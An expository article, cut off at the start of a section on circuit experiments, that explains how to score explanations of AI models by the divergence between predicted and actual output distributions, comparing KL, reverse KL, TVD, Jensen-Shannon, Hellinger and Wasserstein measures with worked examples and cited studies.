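# Measuring explanation quality by divergence between predicted and actual model output distributions

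## An explanation as a prediction of a model's output

An explanation of an AI model is an account of why the model gives its outputs. It can be a diagram of the parts of the network that produce those outputs, a simpler model that behaves in nearly the same way, a set of highlighted words in the input, or a paragraph of English. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies how such models arrive at their outputs, need a way to tell a good explanation from a bad one. One way is to use the explanation to predict the model's output on a given input, then run the model and compare the prediction with the actual output. Modern models output probabilities for many possible answers, so researchers compare two lists of probabilities. A divergence measures how far apart the lists are. It is zero when they are identical and grows as they differ more.

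### Logits and output distributions

A language model takes in text, such as the unfinished sentence "She put butter on the", and outputs a probability for every possible next token. A token is a word or a piece of one. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the model's computation as a running sum. The model holds a vector of numbers for each position in the text, and each component in each layer adds to that vector. After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector at the last position into a raw score, called a logit, for each token in the model's vocabulary.

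Logits can be any size, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. Suppose the vocabulary held only four words (a real one runs to tens of thousands of tokens) and the logits came out like this:

| Next word | Logit | e to that power | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| toast | 3.0 | 20.09 | 57% |
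| bread | 2.5 | 12.18 | 35% |
| popcorn | 1.0 | 2.72 | 8% |
| moon | −3.0 | 0.05 | 0.1% |

The probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits, so adding 10 to all four logits would leave the probabilities unchanged. The logit difference is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong answer. Here, with "toast" as the right answer and "bread" as the wrong one, it is 0.5, which makes "toast" about 1.65 times as likely as "bread".

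The model's output distribution, written P, is the full list of probabilities for one input. To produce text, the software draws one token from P, adds it to the input and runs the model again, so each position has its own P. A classifier also produces an output distribution, but over labels instead of tokens. For example, a topic classifier might compute three logits for a sentence, one each for cooking, decorating and sport, and softmax would turn them into three probabilities.

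### The scoring procedure

To score an explanation, a researcher goes through five steps.

1. Choose a set of inputs that the explanation claims to cover.
2. Run the model on each input and record P.
3. Derive from the explanation a second distribution over the same outputs, written Q.
4. Compute a divergence between P and Q for that input. Common choices are the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which punishes Q hardest for giving little probability to outputs that P favours, and the total variation distance (TVD), the largest gap in probability that P and Q give to any set of outputs.
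5. Average the divergences over all the inputs.

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) score parts of a language model this way in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. They compute the KL divergence for each prompt, then take the mean over prompts. Averaging the probabilities first could let errors cancel out. Suppose the model gives "toast" a probability of 57% on each of two sentences, and an explanation yields 77% for one and 37% for the other. Both averages would be 57%, so the explanation would get a perfect score despite being off by 20 percentage points on each sentence.

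The procedure doesn't use the correct answer. If a badly trained model gave "moon" 40%, a good explanation of that model would also have to give "moon" about 40%. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) make this a rule for evaluation in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. They argue that people should be able to explain a model's mistakes as well as its successes, and that using human-provided correct labels in a test shifts the evaluation towards what the model should have done.

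### Why not just compare the top answers?

A simpler test, top-answer agreement, measures the share of inputs on which P and Q have the same most likely output. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a score of this type, called fidelity, for explanations that can produce decisions themselves.

Suppose one explanation of the butter sentence yields 55% for "toast", 36% for "bread", 8% for "popcorn" and 1% for "moon", while another yields 97% for "toast" and 1% for each of the rest. Both score perfectly on top-answer agreement, but someone relying on the second would expect "bread" only 1% of the time, when the model writes it about one time in three. Reproducing P exactly guarantees the same top answer, but not vice versa.

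Top-answer agreement can also be too strict. If the model gave "toast" 46% and "bread" 45%, an explanation that predicted 45% and 46% would fail, even though each figure is off by only one point. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) makes the same criticism of a test that edits the model's input and checks whether the top label changes. That test counts a label's move from 49% to 51% as an effect, but not a move from 1% to 49%.

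Recording the whole distribution P also captures the variation between runs that comes from sampling tokens at random. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) object to evaluations that treat a single run as definitive, since the same model can answer the same prompt differently each time.

Comparing the whole distribution penalizes an explanation for errors about "popcorn" even if the explanation is meant to cover only the choice between "toast" and "bread". The logit difference avoids this by comparing only those two words, but it can miss a large error. A part of the model could reproduce the gap of 0.5 exactly while giving "popcorn" a probability of 90%. The logit difference also requires someone to pick a right and a wrong answer in advance, and Conmy and colleagues consider it an advantage of KL divergence that it doesn't.

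### Getting Q from different types of explanation

The third step of the procedure takes most of the work, because few explanations include probabilities. In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) distinguish explanations that produce a prediction when given an input from those that only list which features of the input mattered. They remark that measuring the faithfulness of the first kind only requires comparing two functions, which is not specific to explanations. For the second kind, someone has to add a rule for turning the explanation into a prediction, so the score also depends on that rule.

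A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that a researcher proposes as the cause of a behaviour. For example, the researcher might claim that a few attention heads (components that move information from one position in the text to another) carry "butter" forward to the end of the sentence and raise the score of "toast". To get Q, the researcher runs the model on the sentence with those heads working normally and everything outside the circuit disabled. Later components still need input to compute on, so the researcher disables the rest by overwriting its signals with other values, which is called ablation. These replacement values can come from three places.

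Zero ablation replaces a signal with zeros, and mean ablation replaces it with its average over a set of inputs. Resampling ablation replaces it with its value on another input, such as "She put paint on the". To resample, Conmy and colleagues first run the untouched model on the other sentence and store its internal signals. They then run the model on the original sentence, replacing the value on every connection outside the circuit with the stored value. The output probabilities from this second run are Q.

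They prefer resampling, and cite an argument by other researchers that zeros and averages push the network too far from any state it could really be in. With resampling, the choice of the other sentence affects what is tested. "Butter" and "paint" are both nouns for substances and appear in the same place in the same sentence, so the signals that lead the model to predict a noun after "the" are presumably much alike in the two runs, and overwriting one with the other changes little. The resulting Q tests whether the circuit accounts for what separates butter from paint, but not whether it accounts for the grammar, which the overwriting leaves intact.

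An approximation replaces part of the model with something easier to read. A typical replacement is a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites an internal signal as a sum of a few recurring patterns, one of which might be active on words for dairy foods. The rewritten signal takes the place of the original, and the later layers process it as usual to produce the output distribution Q. If the patterns leave out information the model used to choose between "toast" and "popcorn", the probabilities of those words shift.

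A surrogate is a simpler model that stands in for the whole original model, often only for inputs close to a particular case. For the butter sentence, it could be a table of weights in which "butter" adds a certain amount to "toast" and "put" adds a certain amount to "popcorn". A researcher would fit these weights to the model's outputs on many variants of the sentence with words missing. The surrogate's own outputs then serve as Q. *Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations of Bayesian Predictive Models via Kullback-Leibler Projections* (2018) presents KL-LIME, which fits the surrogate by minimizing the KL divergence from the original model's predictions, and proposes the KL value as a measure of the explanation's fidelity. Because the surrogate is fitted to minimize this value, a low value on the inputs used for fitting is weaker evidence of fidelity than a low value on new inputs.

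A predictor, either a person or another model, has to read the explanation and predict the output from it. Jacovi and Goldberg describe forward simulation, in which a person sees the input and the explanation, has no access to the model, and says what the model will answer. This gives a single answer, so to get the distribution Q, the researcher must ask the predictor for probabilities or ask many predictors and count their answers. The predictor also knows English and would have guessed "toast" for the butter sentence without an explanation.

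A list of highlighted words doesn't predict a model's output by itself. Subhash and colleagues note that a common workaround is to run the original model on the highlighted part alone, with everything else set to some neutral value. If the explanation highlights "butter on the", Q is the model's output on that fragment. *Activation Matching for Explanation Generation* (2025) applies the idea to images by looking for a mask that leaves as few pixels visible as possible. One term in the training objective uses KL divergence to pull the class probabilities on the masked image towards those on the full image, and another is meant to preserve the top label.

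### Two uses of a divergence

The literature on explanations, including highlights, often confuses two uses of divergence. The comparisons so far have been between the model's output distribution and the one predicted from the explanation, so a small divergence means the explanation predicted the output well. Researchers also use the same formulas to compare the model's outputs before and after a change to its input, where a small divergence means the change had little effect on the output.

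If "melted" is inserted, so that the sentence reads "She put melted butter on the", the probability of "popcorn" might climb from 8% to 68%. The divergence between the output distributions before and after the insertion measures how much "melted" mattered. It is calculated without using the explanation, so a large value doesn't count against the explanation. Siegel and colleagues measure this shift by TVD, check whether the explanation that accompanies the new output mentions the inserted word, and compute the correlation between the two over many insertions. Explanations score well when they mention words that moved the probabilities a lot and leave out words that hardly moved them. If the inserted word had been "yellow", with almost no effect on P, mentioning it would have counted against the explanation.

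The formula alone doesn't show how a divergence is being used. *XPASC* (2022) removes a feature from the input, computes the KL divergence between the predictions with and without it, and treats a large value as a sign that the feature is important. *Activation Matching for Explanation Generation* also removes part of the input and computes the KL divergence between the model's predictions on the full and reduced versions. But here the reduced input is the explanation, and Q is the model's output on it, so a large value means the explanation has failed.

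### Faithfulness and plausibility

Suppose someone asks a chatbot why it finished a sentence with "toast", and it replies that people often butter toast at breakfast. This explanation is sensible, but it may have nothing to do with what happened in the network. The model may have produced "toast" only because the word appeared with "butter" in its training text.

Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish between plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. Neither guarantees the other. A program that learns to write explanations by imitating human ones will tend to produce text that is plausible but not necessarily faithful. To illustrate the harm, they describe a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation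 gives the actual basis for the forecast.

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that the explanations language models write about themselves come from the same process as their answers, with no access to information about that process, and are therefore unlikely to be real introspection. They also point out that an explanation can be faithful when the answer is wrong. A faithful account of why the model said "moon" should sound absurd.

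People's ratings of explanations measure plausibility rather than faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who could judge whether an explanation is faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also reject better performance by users as evidence of faithfulness. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model when content words were highlighted and would make better decisions, even though every highlight would be false as a description of the model. Forward simulation also involves people, but they predict the model's output, and their predictions are checked against what the model actually outputs.

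An explanation can predict a model's outputs without describing the process that produced them. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) says that researchers can't observe a model's decision-making directly, so they assess faithfulness through proxies, each with its own assumptions. Jacovi and Goldberg state the assumption behind comparing outputs, which is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. It is fairly safe to infer different reasoning from different predictions. If an explanation leads to 5% for "toast" where the model gives 57%, there is an error in the explanation or in how the researcher derived Q from it. Inferring the same reasoning from the same predictions is much less safe, because a list of the model's recorded probabilities would score zero divergence on every sentence in the list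 without explaining any of the predictions.

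## What each divergence measures

When two explanations predict a model's output imperfectly, the choice of divergence can determine which looks better. Suppose a model is completing "Take these tablets with" and has only three words to choose from. One explanation predicts the distribution Q1, and another predicts Q2.

| Next word | Model (P) | Q1 | Q2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| food | 70% | 60% | 70.5% |
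| water | 29% | 39% | 29.499% |
| alcohol | 1% | 1% | 0.001% |

Q1 is off by 10 percentage points on both "food" and "water" but is correct for "alcohol". Q2 is never off by more than one point, but it puts "alcohol" at once in 100,000 completions, when the model actually writes it once in 100. Q1 is the better explanation by KL divergence (0.022 nats, versus 0.059 for Q2), but Q2 is better by a factor of ten by TVD (0.010, versus 0.100 for Q1).

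### KL divergence as extra log loss

The KL divergence depends on the ratio between P and Q. For each output x, it takes the logarithm of P(x)/Q(x), multiplies it by P(x), and adds up the results:

D(P||Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x))

Natural logarithms give the divergence in nats, and dividing by 0.693 converts it to bits. For Q2, "food" and "water" each contribute about −0.005, and "alcohol" contributes 0.01 × log(1,000), or 0.069. The total is never negative, even when some terms are.

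The formula is easier to understand as a score for forecasts. If a forecaster gives probability Q(x) to the output that actually occurs, the log loss is −log Q(x). It is zero for a forecaster who was certain and right, and it grows without limit as Q(x) approaches zero. When the model writes "alcohol", the log loss is 4.6 nats under Q1 and 11.5 nats under Q2. If the outputs come from P, the expected log loss is −Σ P(x) log Q(x). Adding and subtracting Σ P(x) log P(x) splits this into two parts:

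−Σ P(x) log Q(x) = −Σ P(x) log P(x) + Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x))

The first term on the right is the entropy of P, and the second is D(P||Q). Entropy is the loss that remains even for a forecaster who knows P exactly, because the model's choice of word is partly random. Here it is 0.655 nats. The expected log loss is 0.677 nats for Q1 and 0.714 for Q2, and subtracting the entropy leaves KL divergences of 0.022 and 0.059.

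KL divergence also measures wasted storage. An efficient code gives short codewords to likely outputs, using about −log₂ Q(x) bits for an output with predicted probability Q(x). If the code is designed for Q but the outputs come from P, the KL divergence is the average number of extra bits per output, which is 0.032 for Q1 and 0.085 for Q2.

KL divergence is sensitive to errors on rare outputs, but less so the rarer the output is. Q2 understates the probability of "alcohol" a thousandfold, which matters because the model writes the word 1% of the time. If the model wrote it once in a million completions, the same error would add only 0.000007 nats. But if Q gives zero probability to any output that P allows, however rare, the KL divergence is infinite by the usual convention, which Gibbs and Su (2002) give in *On choosing and bounding probability metrics*.

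### Reverse KL

Swapping P and Q gives the reverse KL divergence:

D(Q||P) = Σ Q(x) log(Q(x)/P(x))

This divergence is 0.023 nats for Q1 and 0.010 for Q2, so Q2 is now the better explanation. The error on "alcohol" has hardly any effect because it is weighted by Q2's probability of 0.001% instead of the model's 1%.

The gap between the two directions can be much larger. Suppose a model gives each of two answers 50% of the time, and an explanation predicts the first answer with certainty. The KL divergence is infinite, because the explanation assigns zero probability to an answer the model gives half the time. The reverse KL is only 0.693 nats, because the model gives the predicted answer the other half of the time. If the model instead always gives the first answer and the explanation predicts 50% for each, the two values swap.

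Forward KL divergence penalizes an explanation mainly for leaving out things the model does, while reverse KL penalizes it mainly for predicting things the model doesn't do. Forward KL suits explanations used as forecasts, because forecasts are tested on the model's outputs. Reverse KL is more useful to a researcher who wants to generate text from the explanation and know whether the model might have written it.

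As Gibbs and Su point out, KL divergence isn't a true distance. It is asymmetric, and it breaks the triangle inequality, the rule that a direct route is never longer than a detour. The inequality matters when someone simplifies an explanation that is itself an approximation. TVD satisfies it, so if the first explanation is within a TVD of 0.1 of the model, and the simplified version is within 0.1 of the first, then the simplified version is within 0.2 of the model. Adding the two KL divergences wouldn't give a similar limit on the KL divergence between the simplified version and the model.

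### Why a gap in loss on real text is not a KL divergence

A language model's loss on a text is its average log loss on the actual next tokens. A researcher can compute this loss for the original model and for a version rebuilt from the explanation, then report the difference. The difference is in nats, like a KL divergence, but it isn't one because the tokens scored come from the text rather than from P.

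Suppose the model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the explanation predicts 0.9 and 0.1. If the first token is the one in the text, the model's loss is 0.357 nats and the explanation's is 0.105. The explanation's loss is 0.251 nats lower, even though its prediction of the model's distribution is wrong, with a KL divergence of 0.154 nats.

Averaging over more text doesn't solve the problem. Let R be the distribution of the tokens that really follow in such contexts. The average increase in loss on replacing P with Q is

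Σ R(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)) = D(R||Q) − D(R||P)

The average gap equals D(P||Q) if R and P are the same, which would require a model that predicts text perfectly. In the example, the gap is 0.154 nats if the first token comes next 70% of the time, as the model predicts. The gap is zero if that token comes next a little over 81% of the time, and above that the explanation has a lower loss than the model.

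Kalai and Vempala (2024) note in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that training a language model to maximize the likelihood of its training text is equivalent to minimizing the KL divergence between the model and the distribution of that text. Loss therefore measures how well a model fits the text. Two models can fit it equally well and still make different predictions, so a small gap in loss between the original model and the rebuilt version shows that they predict text about equally well, but not that they behave alike.

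### Total variation distance

TVD compares probabilities by subtraction. It has two equivalent formulas:

TVD(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)| = the largest value of P(S) − Q(S) over all sets of outputs S

The sum is halved because probabilities total one, so if Q is lower on some outputs, it must be higher on others by the same amount, and the sum counts that amount twice. The set with the largest gap is "food" for Q1 (70% against 60%) and "alcohol" for Q2 (1% against 0.001%).

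We can interpret TVD through a guessing game. Someone flips a fair coin to choose between P and Q, draws one word from the chosen distribution, and shows it to a player who knows both distributions. The player's best strategy is to guess whichever distribution gives the word the higher probability. This wins with probability ½(1 + TVD), which is 55% for Q1 and 50.5% for Q2, compared with 50% for blind guessing. The player can hardly tell Q2 from the model's distribution from one word, because the word that would distinguish them almost never appears.

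Gibbs and Su also interpret TVD using pairs of words, one drawn from P and one from Q. If the draws are coordinated to match as often as possible, TVD is the share of pairs that still differ. Words from Q1 could match the model's words 90% of the time, and words from Q2 99%.

TVD also limits the error in average scores. For any score between 0 and 1, such as a rating of how harmful each output is, the averages under P and Q differ by at most the TVD. Kulynych and Asoodeh (2026) use this fact in *Integral Probability Boundaries* but object that the guarantee is weak for rare events. If we know only that Q2 gives "alcohol" a probability of 0.001% and that the TVD is 0.01, the model's real probability could be anything from zero to about 1%, a thousand times what Q2 predicts.

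Their alternative is a curve that gives the highest average a score could have under P for each average it could have under Q. In one of their examples, three groups make up 70%, 20% and 10% of one population and 40%, 20% and 40% of another. The TVD is 0.3, so if a classifier's accuracy within each group doesn't change, one that is right 50% of the time on the first population could be right 20% to 80% of the time on the second. The curve narrows that range to between 29% and 71%. A curve is harder to report or rank than a single number, but it shows how much a prediction about rare outputs could be off.

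### Jensen-Shannon divergence and Hellinger distance

The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares P and Q with their average, M = ½(P + Q), instead of with each other:

JS(P, Q) = ½ D(P||M) + ½ D(Q||M)

M gives every output at least half the probability that P gives it, so the ratio P(x)/M(x) can't exceed 2. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is therefore finite even when Q contains zeros, with a maximum of 0.693 nats. It is also symmetric. In the guessing game, it measures how much information one word gives the player, on average, about which distribution the word came from. Its value is 0.0056 nats for Q1 and 0.0034 for Q2. Some papers report its square root, called the Jensen-Shannon distance.

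The Hellinger distance takes the square root of each probability before subtracting:

H(P, Q) = √( Σ (√P(x) − √Q(x))² )

Hellinger distance compares the square roots of probabilities, which magnifies differences near zero. The drop in "alcohol" from 1% to 0.001% becomes 0.100 to 0.003, a larger change than the drop in "food" from 70% to 60% (0.837 to 0.775). The distance is 0.106 for Q1 and 0.097 for Q2, so Q2 is only slightly closer to the actual distribution. Hellinger distance is more sensitive to the missing "alcohol" than TVD is, but it stays finite where KL divergence would be infinite.

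### Wasserstein distance

The measures so far use only the probabilities and ignore what the outputs mean, so none of them would change if "water" and "alcohol" swapped places in every column of the table. To a person taking tablets, though, confusing "food" with "water" is a smaller error than leaving out "alcohol".

The Wasserstein distance accounts for such differences with a penalty, c(x, y), for mistaking output x for output y. It is the lowest total penalty for turning P into Q by moving probability between outputs, where the penalty for each move is the amount moved times c. If every mistake has a penalty of 1, the distance equals TVD. Suppose instead that the penalty is 0.05 for mistaking "food" for "water" and 1 for any mistake involving "alcohol". Turning P into Q1 means moving 0.10 from "food" to "water", for a penalty of 0.005. Turning P into Q2 means moving about 0.01 from "alcohol"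 to the other two words, for a penalty of 0.010, so Q1 is now the better explanation.

The ranking depends on the distance someone chose between "food" and "water", and Q2 would be better again with any distance above 0.1. A researcher could derive the distances from a model's measure of similarity between words, but then an error in that measure becomes an error in the score. *Statistical Aspects of Wasserstein Distances* (2018) shows that the Wasserstein distance is at least the TVD times the smallest distance between different outcomes and at most the TVD times the largest, so the two measures can rank predictions differently only if the distances between outcomes vary.

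The table below gives the results for the tablets example, using a cost of 0.05 for mistaking "food" for "water".

| Measure | Range | Symmetric | Infinite when | Q1 | Q2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0 upwards | No | Q rules out something P allows | 0.022 | 0.059 |
| Reverse KL | 0 upwards | No | P rules out something Q allows | 0.023 | 0.010 |
| TVD | 0 to 1 | Yes | Never | 0.100 | 0.010 |
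| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0 to 0.693 | Yes | Never | 0.0056 | 0.0034 |
| Hellinger distance | 0 to 1.414 | Yes | Never | 0.106 | 0.097 |
| Wasserstein distance | 0 to the largest cost | Yes, if the costs are | Never, if the costs are finite | 0.005 | 0.010 |

Only comparisons within a row are meaningful. Even values of the same measure may not be comparable across papers, because conventions vary. Gibbs and Su warn that some authors define TVD as twice the value used here, and that others rescale the Hellinger distance so that its maximum is 1. The logit difference between "food" and "water" would not include "alcohol".

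### Converting between KL and TVD

A small KL divergence guarantees a small TVD. The best-known guarantee is Pinsker's inequality:

TVD(P, Q) ≤ √( ½ D(P||Q) )

Canonne (2022), in *A short note on an inequality between KL and TV*, presents a proof that the KL divergence is at least twice the square of the TVD. Canonne merges all the outputs into two, "in S" and "not in S", where S is the set of outputs on which P and Q differ most. Merging leaves the TVD unchanged and can't increase the KL divergence, so it is enough to prove the inequality for two outputs. If P and Q give "in S" probabilities p and q, the KL divergence is the integral of (p − t)/(t(1 − t)) from t = q to t = p. Since t(1 − t) is never more than ¼, the integral is at least 2(p − q)², and p − q is the TVD.

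For Q1, Pinsker's inequality limits the TVD to 0.105, close to the actual 0.100. For Q2, the limit is 0.172, far above the actual 0.010, because almost all of the KL divergence comes from one rare word. The inequality also holds for averages. If the mean KL divergence over many inputs is 0.02 nats, the mean TVD is at most 0.1, although a few inputs can have much larger errors.

Above 2 nats, Pinsker's limit exceeds 1 and is useless, since TVD can't exceed 1 anyway. Canonne recommends the Bretagnolle-Huber inequality, which always gives a limit below 1 if the KL divergence is finite:

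TVD(P, Q) ≤ √( 1 − e^(−D(P||Q)) )

One proof of the Bretagnolle-Huber inequality adds up the smaller of P(x) and Q(x) over all outputs, which gives 1 − TVD, and then the larger, which gives 1 + TVD. The product of the two sums is 1 − TVD², and the Cauchy-Schwarz and Jensen inequalities show that this is at least e^(−D(P||Q)). Rearranging gives TVD ≤ √(1 − e^(−D(P||Q))). According to *On f-Divergences* (2018), Pinsker's inequality gives the tighter limit on TVD when D(P||Q) is at most 1.594 nats, and Bretagnolle-Huber gives the tighter one above that.

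A small KL divergence guarantees a small TVD, but a small TVD does not guarantee a small KL divergence. If Q2 had given "alcohol" a probability of zero, its TVD would still have been about 0.01, but its KL divergence would have been infinite. A large TVD does set a minimum for the KL divergence. For example, a TVD of 0.1 requires a KL divergence of at least 0.02 nats.

### From single tokens to whole texts

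Most studies compare P and Q one token at a time, but people usually care about whole answers. A language model's probability for a text is the product of its probabilities for each token given the tokens before it, so the log-probability is a sum. The KL divergence between two models' distributions over whole texts is therefore the sum of the KL divergences at each position, averaged over texts that P generates. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) uses this result, the chain rule for KL divergence.

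Small errors therefore add up, so an average of 0.01 nats per token comes to 5 nats over 500 tokens. For one token, Pinsker's inequality limits the TVD to about 0.07, so a player of the guessing game would win at most 53.5% of the time. For all 500 tokens, it gives no useful limit, and the Bretagnolle-Huber inequality allows a TVD of up to 0.997.

The actual TVD over 500 tokens depends on how the errors are distributed, and it can come close to this limit if they are spread evenly. For example, a fair coin and a coin that lands heads 57% of the time are about 0.01 nats apart. One flip barely distinguishes them, but over 500 flips the TVD is about 0.88, and the player can identify the coin correctly 94% of the time. Alternatively, all 5 nats could come from 1% of the model's answers, to which the explanation gives almost no probability. The TVD would then be about 0.01, and the explanation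 would be accurate for the other 99% of answers.

The average in the chain rule has to be over texts that the model generates. If a researcher measures the divergence at each position in a human-written text, every term is a KL divergence between P and Q for that position, but the total isn't the KL divergence between the distributions over whole texts. The model might write very different texts, and the explanation might do better or worse on those.

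TVD has no chain rule of this kind. *On the tensorization of the variational distance* (2024) notes that even in the simplest case, where each position is independent of the others, the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with length, so computing the TVD directly becomes impractical. Hellinger distance is easier to handle in this case. Gibbs and Su show that 1 − ½H² for the whole sequence is the product of its values at each position. In a language model, each token depends on the earlier ones, so this shortcut doesn't apply directly.

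### Estimating a divergence from samples

For a single token, a researcher who has both lists of probabilities can compute any of these measures exactly. The researcher has to estimate the divergence from samples when the outputs are whole texts, because the list of possible texts is endless, or when the model's probabilities aren't available, as with some commercial models.

If you can compute the probability of any text under both P and Q, the simplest way to estimate the KL divergence is to generate texts from P and average log(P(x)/Q(x)) over them. This Monte Carlo estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over many repetitions, but Amini and colleagues stress that single estimates vary a lot and can even be negative, which is impossible for a true KL divergence.

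The tablets example shows how this can mislead. For Q2, the log ratio is slightly negative when the model writes "food" or "water" and 6.9 when it writes "alcohol". The word "alcohol", the only one on which Q2 is badly wrong, has a 37% chance of never appearing in 100 draws from the model. The estimate for Q2 would then be about −0.01 nats instead of 0.059, and Q2 would usually look better than Q1.

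Amini and colleagues reduce the noise with a technique called Rao-Blackwellization. They still generate texts from P, but at each position they compute the exact KL divergence between the two next-token distributions instead of the log ratio for the one token that P produced. They then add these up over the text. In the tablets example this would give the exact answer, because there is only one position and the calculation includes "alcohol" whether or not the model wrote it. Some noise remains for longer texts, because their earlier tokens are still random. Amini and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased, never negative, and never more variable than the Monte Carlo estimate. It adds little computation, since the models calculate all the next-token probabilities anyway.

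They tested the method on two versions of GPT-2, a small OpenAI language model, from before and after it was trained to write positive film reviews. Using 512 prompts and 4,000 generated texts per prompt, they estimated the KL divergence at 6.76 nats. With one text per prompt, the standard deviation was 0.16 for the Monte Carlo estimate and 0.11 for theirs. A popular alternative did much worse, averaging 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. It avoids negative values by adding Q(x)/P(x) − 1 to each log ratio, and this term becomes very large when P generates a text that is far more likely under Q. The experiment compared two versions of a model rather than a model and an explanation, but the calculation is the same.

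If a model's probabilities are hidden but each explanation's are known, a researcher can still rank the explanations by KL divergence. The researcher samples outputs from the model and computes the average of −log Q(x) for each explanation. This average loss estimates the entropy of P plus the KL divergence. The entropy is unknown, but it is the same for every explanation of that model, so the explanation with the lowest average loss also has the lowest estimated KL divergence. The size of the divergence remains unknown, because an average loss of 0.7 nats could come from a poor explanation or from a model whose answers are very random.

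If both sets of probabilities are hidden, the researcher has to estimate them by counting answers, which tends to make P and Q look further apart than they are. Suppose P and Q each give two answers a probability of 50%, and the researcher draws 100 answers from each. The true TVD is zero, but the TVD between the two sets of counts will be about 0.06 on average. With 10,000 draws from each, it will be about 0.006. The problem is worse with more possible answers. *A short note on learning discrete distributions* (Canonne, 2020) proves how many samples it takes to learn a distribution over a known number of outcomes to a chosen accuracy, measured by TVD, Hellinger distance or KL divergence.

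Grouping the answers, for example into "yes", "no" and "other", makes counting more reliable. But merging outputs can lower KL divergence and TVD, and never raises them, so the distributions may look closer than they are. The same can happen when a company reveals only a model's few most likely tokens and the researcher groups the rest.

Another option is to train a classifier to tell samples of P from samples of Q. If each sample is equally likely to come from P or Q, no classifier can be right more often than ½(1 + TVD), so one that is right 70% of the time on fresh samples implies a TVD of at least about 0.4. A classifier that fails doesn't prove that the TVD is small, because a better one might succeed.

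KL divergence is difficult to estimate by counting sampled answers. If an answer never appears in a sample from Q, its estimated probability is zero, and the KL divergence is infinite if the model ever gives that answer. Researchers usually avoid this by adding a small number to every probability, but the score then depends on the number. Suppose P gives an answer 10% and the estimate of Q gives it zero. Replacing the zero with 0.00001 makes that answer contribute 0.92 nats, while replacing it with 0.0000000001 makes it contribute 2.07.

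### When a uniform guess has the best KL divergence

Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe ran into this problem in an experiment on human disagreement, reported in *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanations* (2023). For each of 122 pairs of statements, they asked at least 10 people whether the first statement made the second true, made it false, or left it open. People often disagreed, so each pair had a distribution over three labels. The researchers then asked GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, to predict these distributions for new pairs. The target P was therefore a distribution of human judgements, not model output, and the experiment didn't test explanations of how a model works.

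GPT-3's prompt began with 16 solved examples. In some versions, the examples included people's written reasons for their labels. As a baseline, the researchers scored a uniform guess that gave each label a probability of one third for every pair. They also scored a prediction that put all the probability on the label most people had chosen.

| Prediction | KL divergence (nats) | Jensen-Shannon distance |
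|---|---|---|
| Uniform guess | 0.348 | 0.285 |
| GPT-3, reasons before prediction | 0.682 | 0.272 |
| GPT-3, prediction before reasons | 0.982 | 0.278 |
| GPT-3, 32 examples without reasons | 1.147 | 0.268 |
| GPT-3, 16 examples without reasons | 1.302 | 0.284 |
| Most common label only | 4.066 | 0.363 |

The uniform guess had the best KL divergence by a wide margin, despite containing no information about any of the pairs. By Jensen-Shannon distance, all four versions of GPT-3 beat it, though one did so by only 0.001. They also beat it by TVD. (The published TVDs seem to be double the usual definition. The uniform guess has a listed average of 0.665, but a uniform guess over three labels can't have a TVD above 0.667, and would come that close only if people had almost always agreed.)

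Jiang and colleagues attribute the result to how KL divergence treats zeros. Without reasons in the prompt, GPT-3 wrongly gave some label a probability of zero for 40% of the pairs. The researchers added 0.00001 to every probability to keep the divergence finite, but each such label still added a large penalty. A uniform guess avoids this penalty because its KL divergence is log 3 minus the entropy of P, which is at most 1.1 nats, even when everyone agrees. The researchers conclude that differences in KL divergence may not be meaningful among predictions that all do worse than a uniform guess.

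That conclusion is reasonable for this experiment, where the size of the penalty depended on the number 0.00001. But under log loss, assigning one third to each answer is a better strategy than relying on a forecaster who often rules out answers that people go on to give, so the uniform guess's better score doesn't reveal a flaw in the formula. KL divergence rewards this kind of caution, and a cautious prediction can score well without being specific. The same arithmetic applies when P comes from a model, so the score of a uniform guess is a useful baseline for an explanation that predicts a few possible labels.

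Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Seeing the Big through the Small*, found a similar pattern with 341 pairs of statements and a target based on 100 people's judgements of each. A uniform guess had a KL divergence of 0.364 nats. The labels chosen by four expert linguists did far worse, at 3.604, although they were closer to the target by TVD (0.296 against 0.350). With only four people, a label can easily get no votes even if a fair share of the 100 chose it. Here, though, predictions from the language model Llama 3 did better than the uniform guess, with a KL divergence as low as 0.212.

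Chen and colleagues also used distance correlation, which covers all the pairs together. It measures whether pairs of statements with similar distributions in the target also have similar distributions in the prediction. A uniform guess is the same for every pair, so it scores 0, while the four linguists' labels score 0.688 out of 1.

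## Experiments that run only part of the model

A circuit is one of the easiest explanations to test by divergence, because a researcher can get Q by running the circuit with the rest of the model ablated. Researchers use these runs to check proposed circuits and to search for new ones. A search involves thousands of decisions about which parts of the model to keep or delete, each made by comparing scores, so the choice of score can greatly change the resulting circuit.

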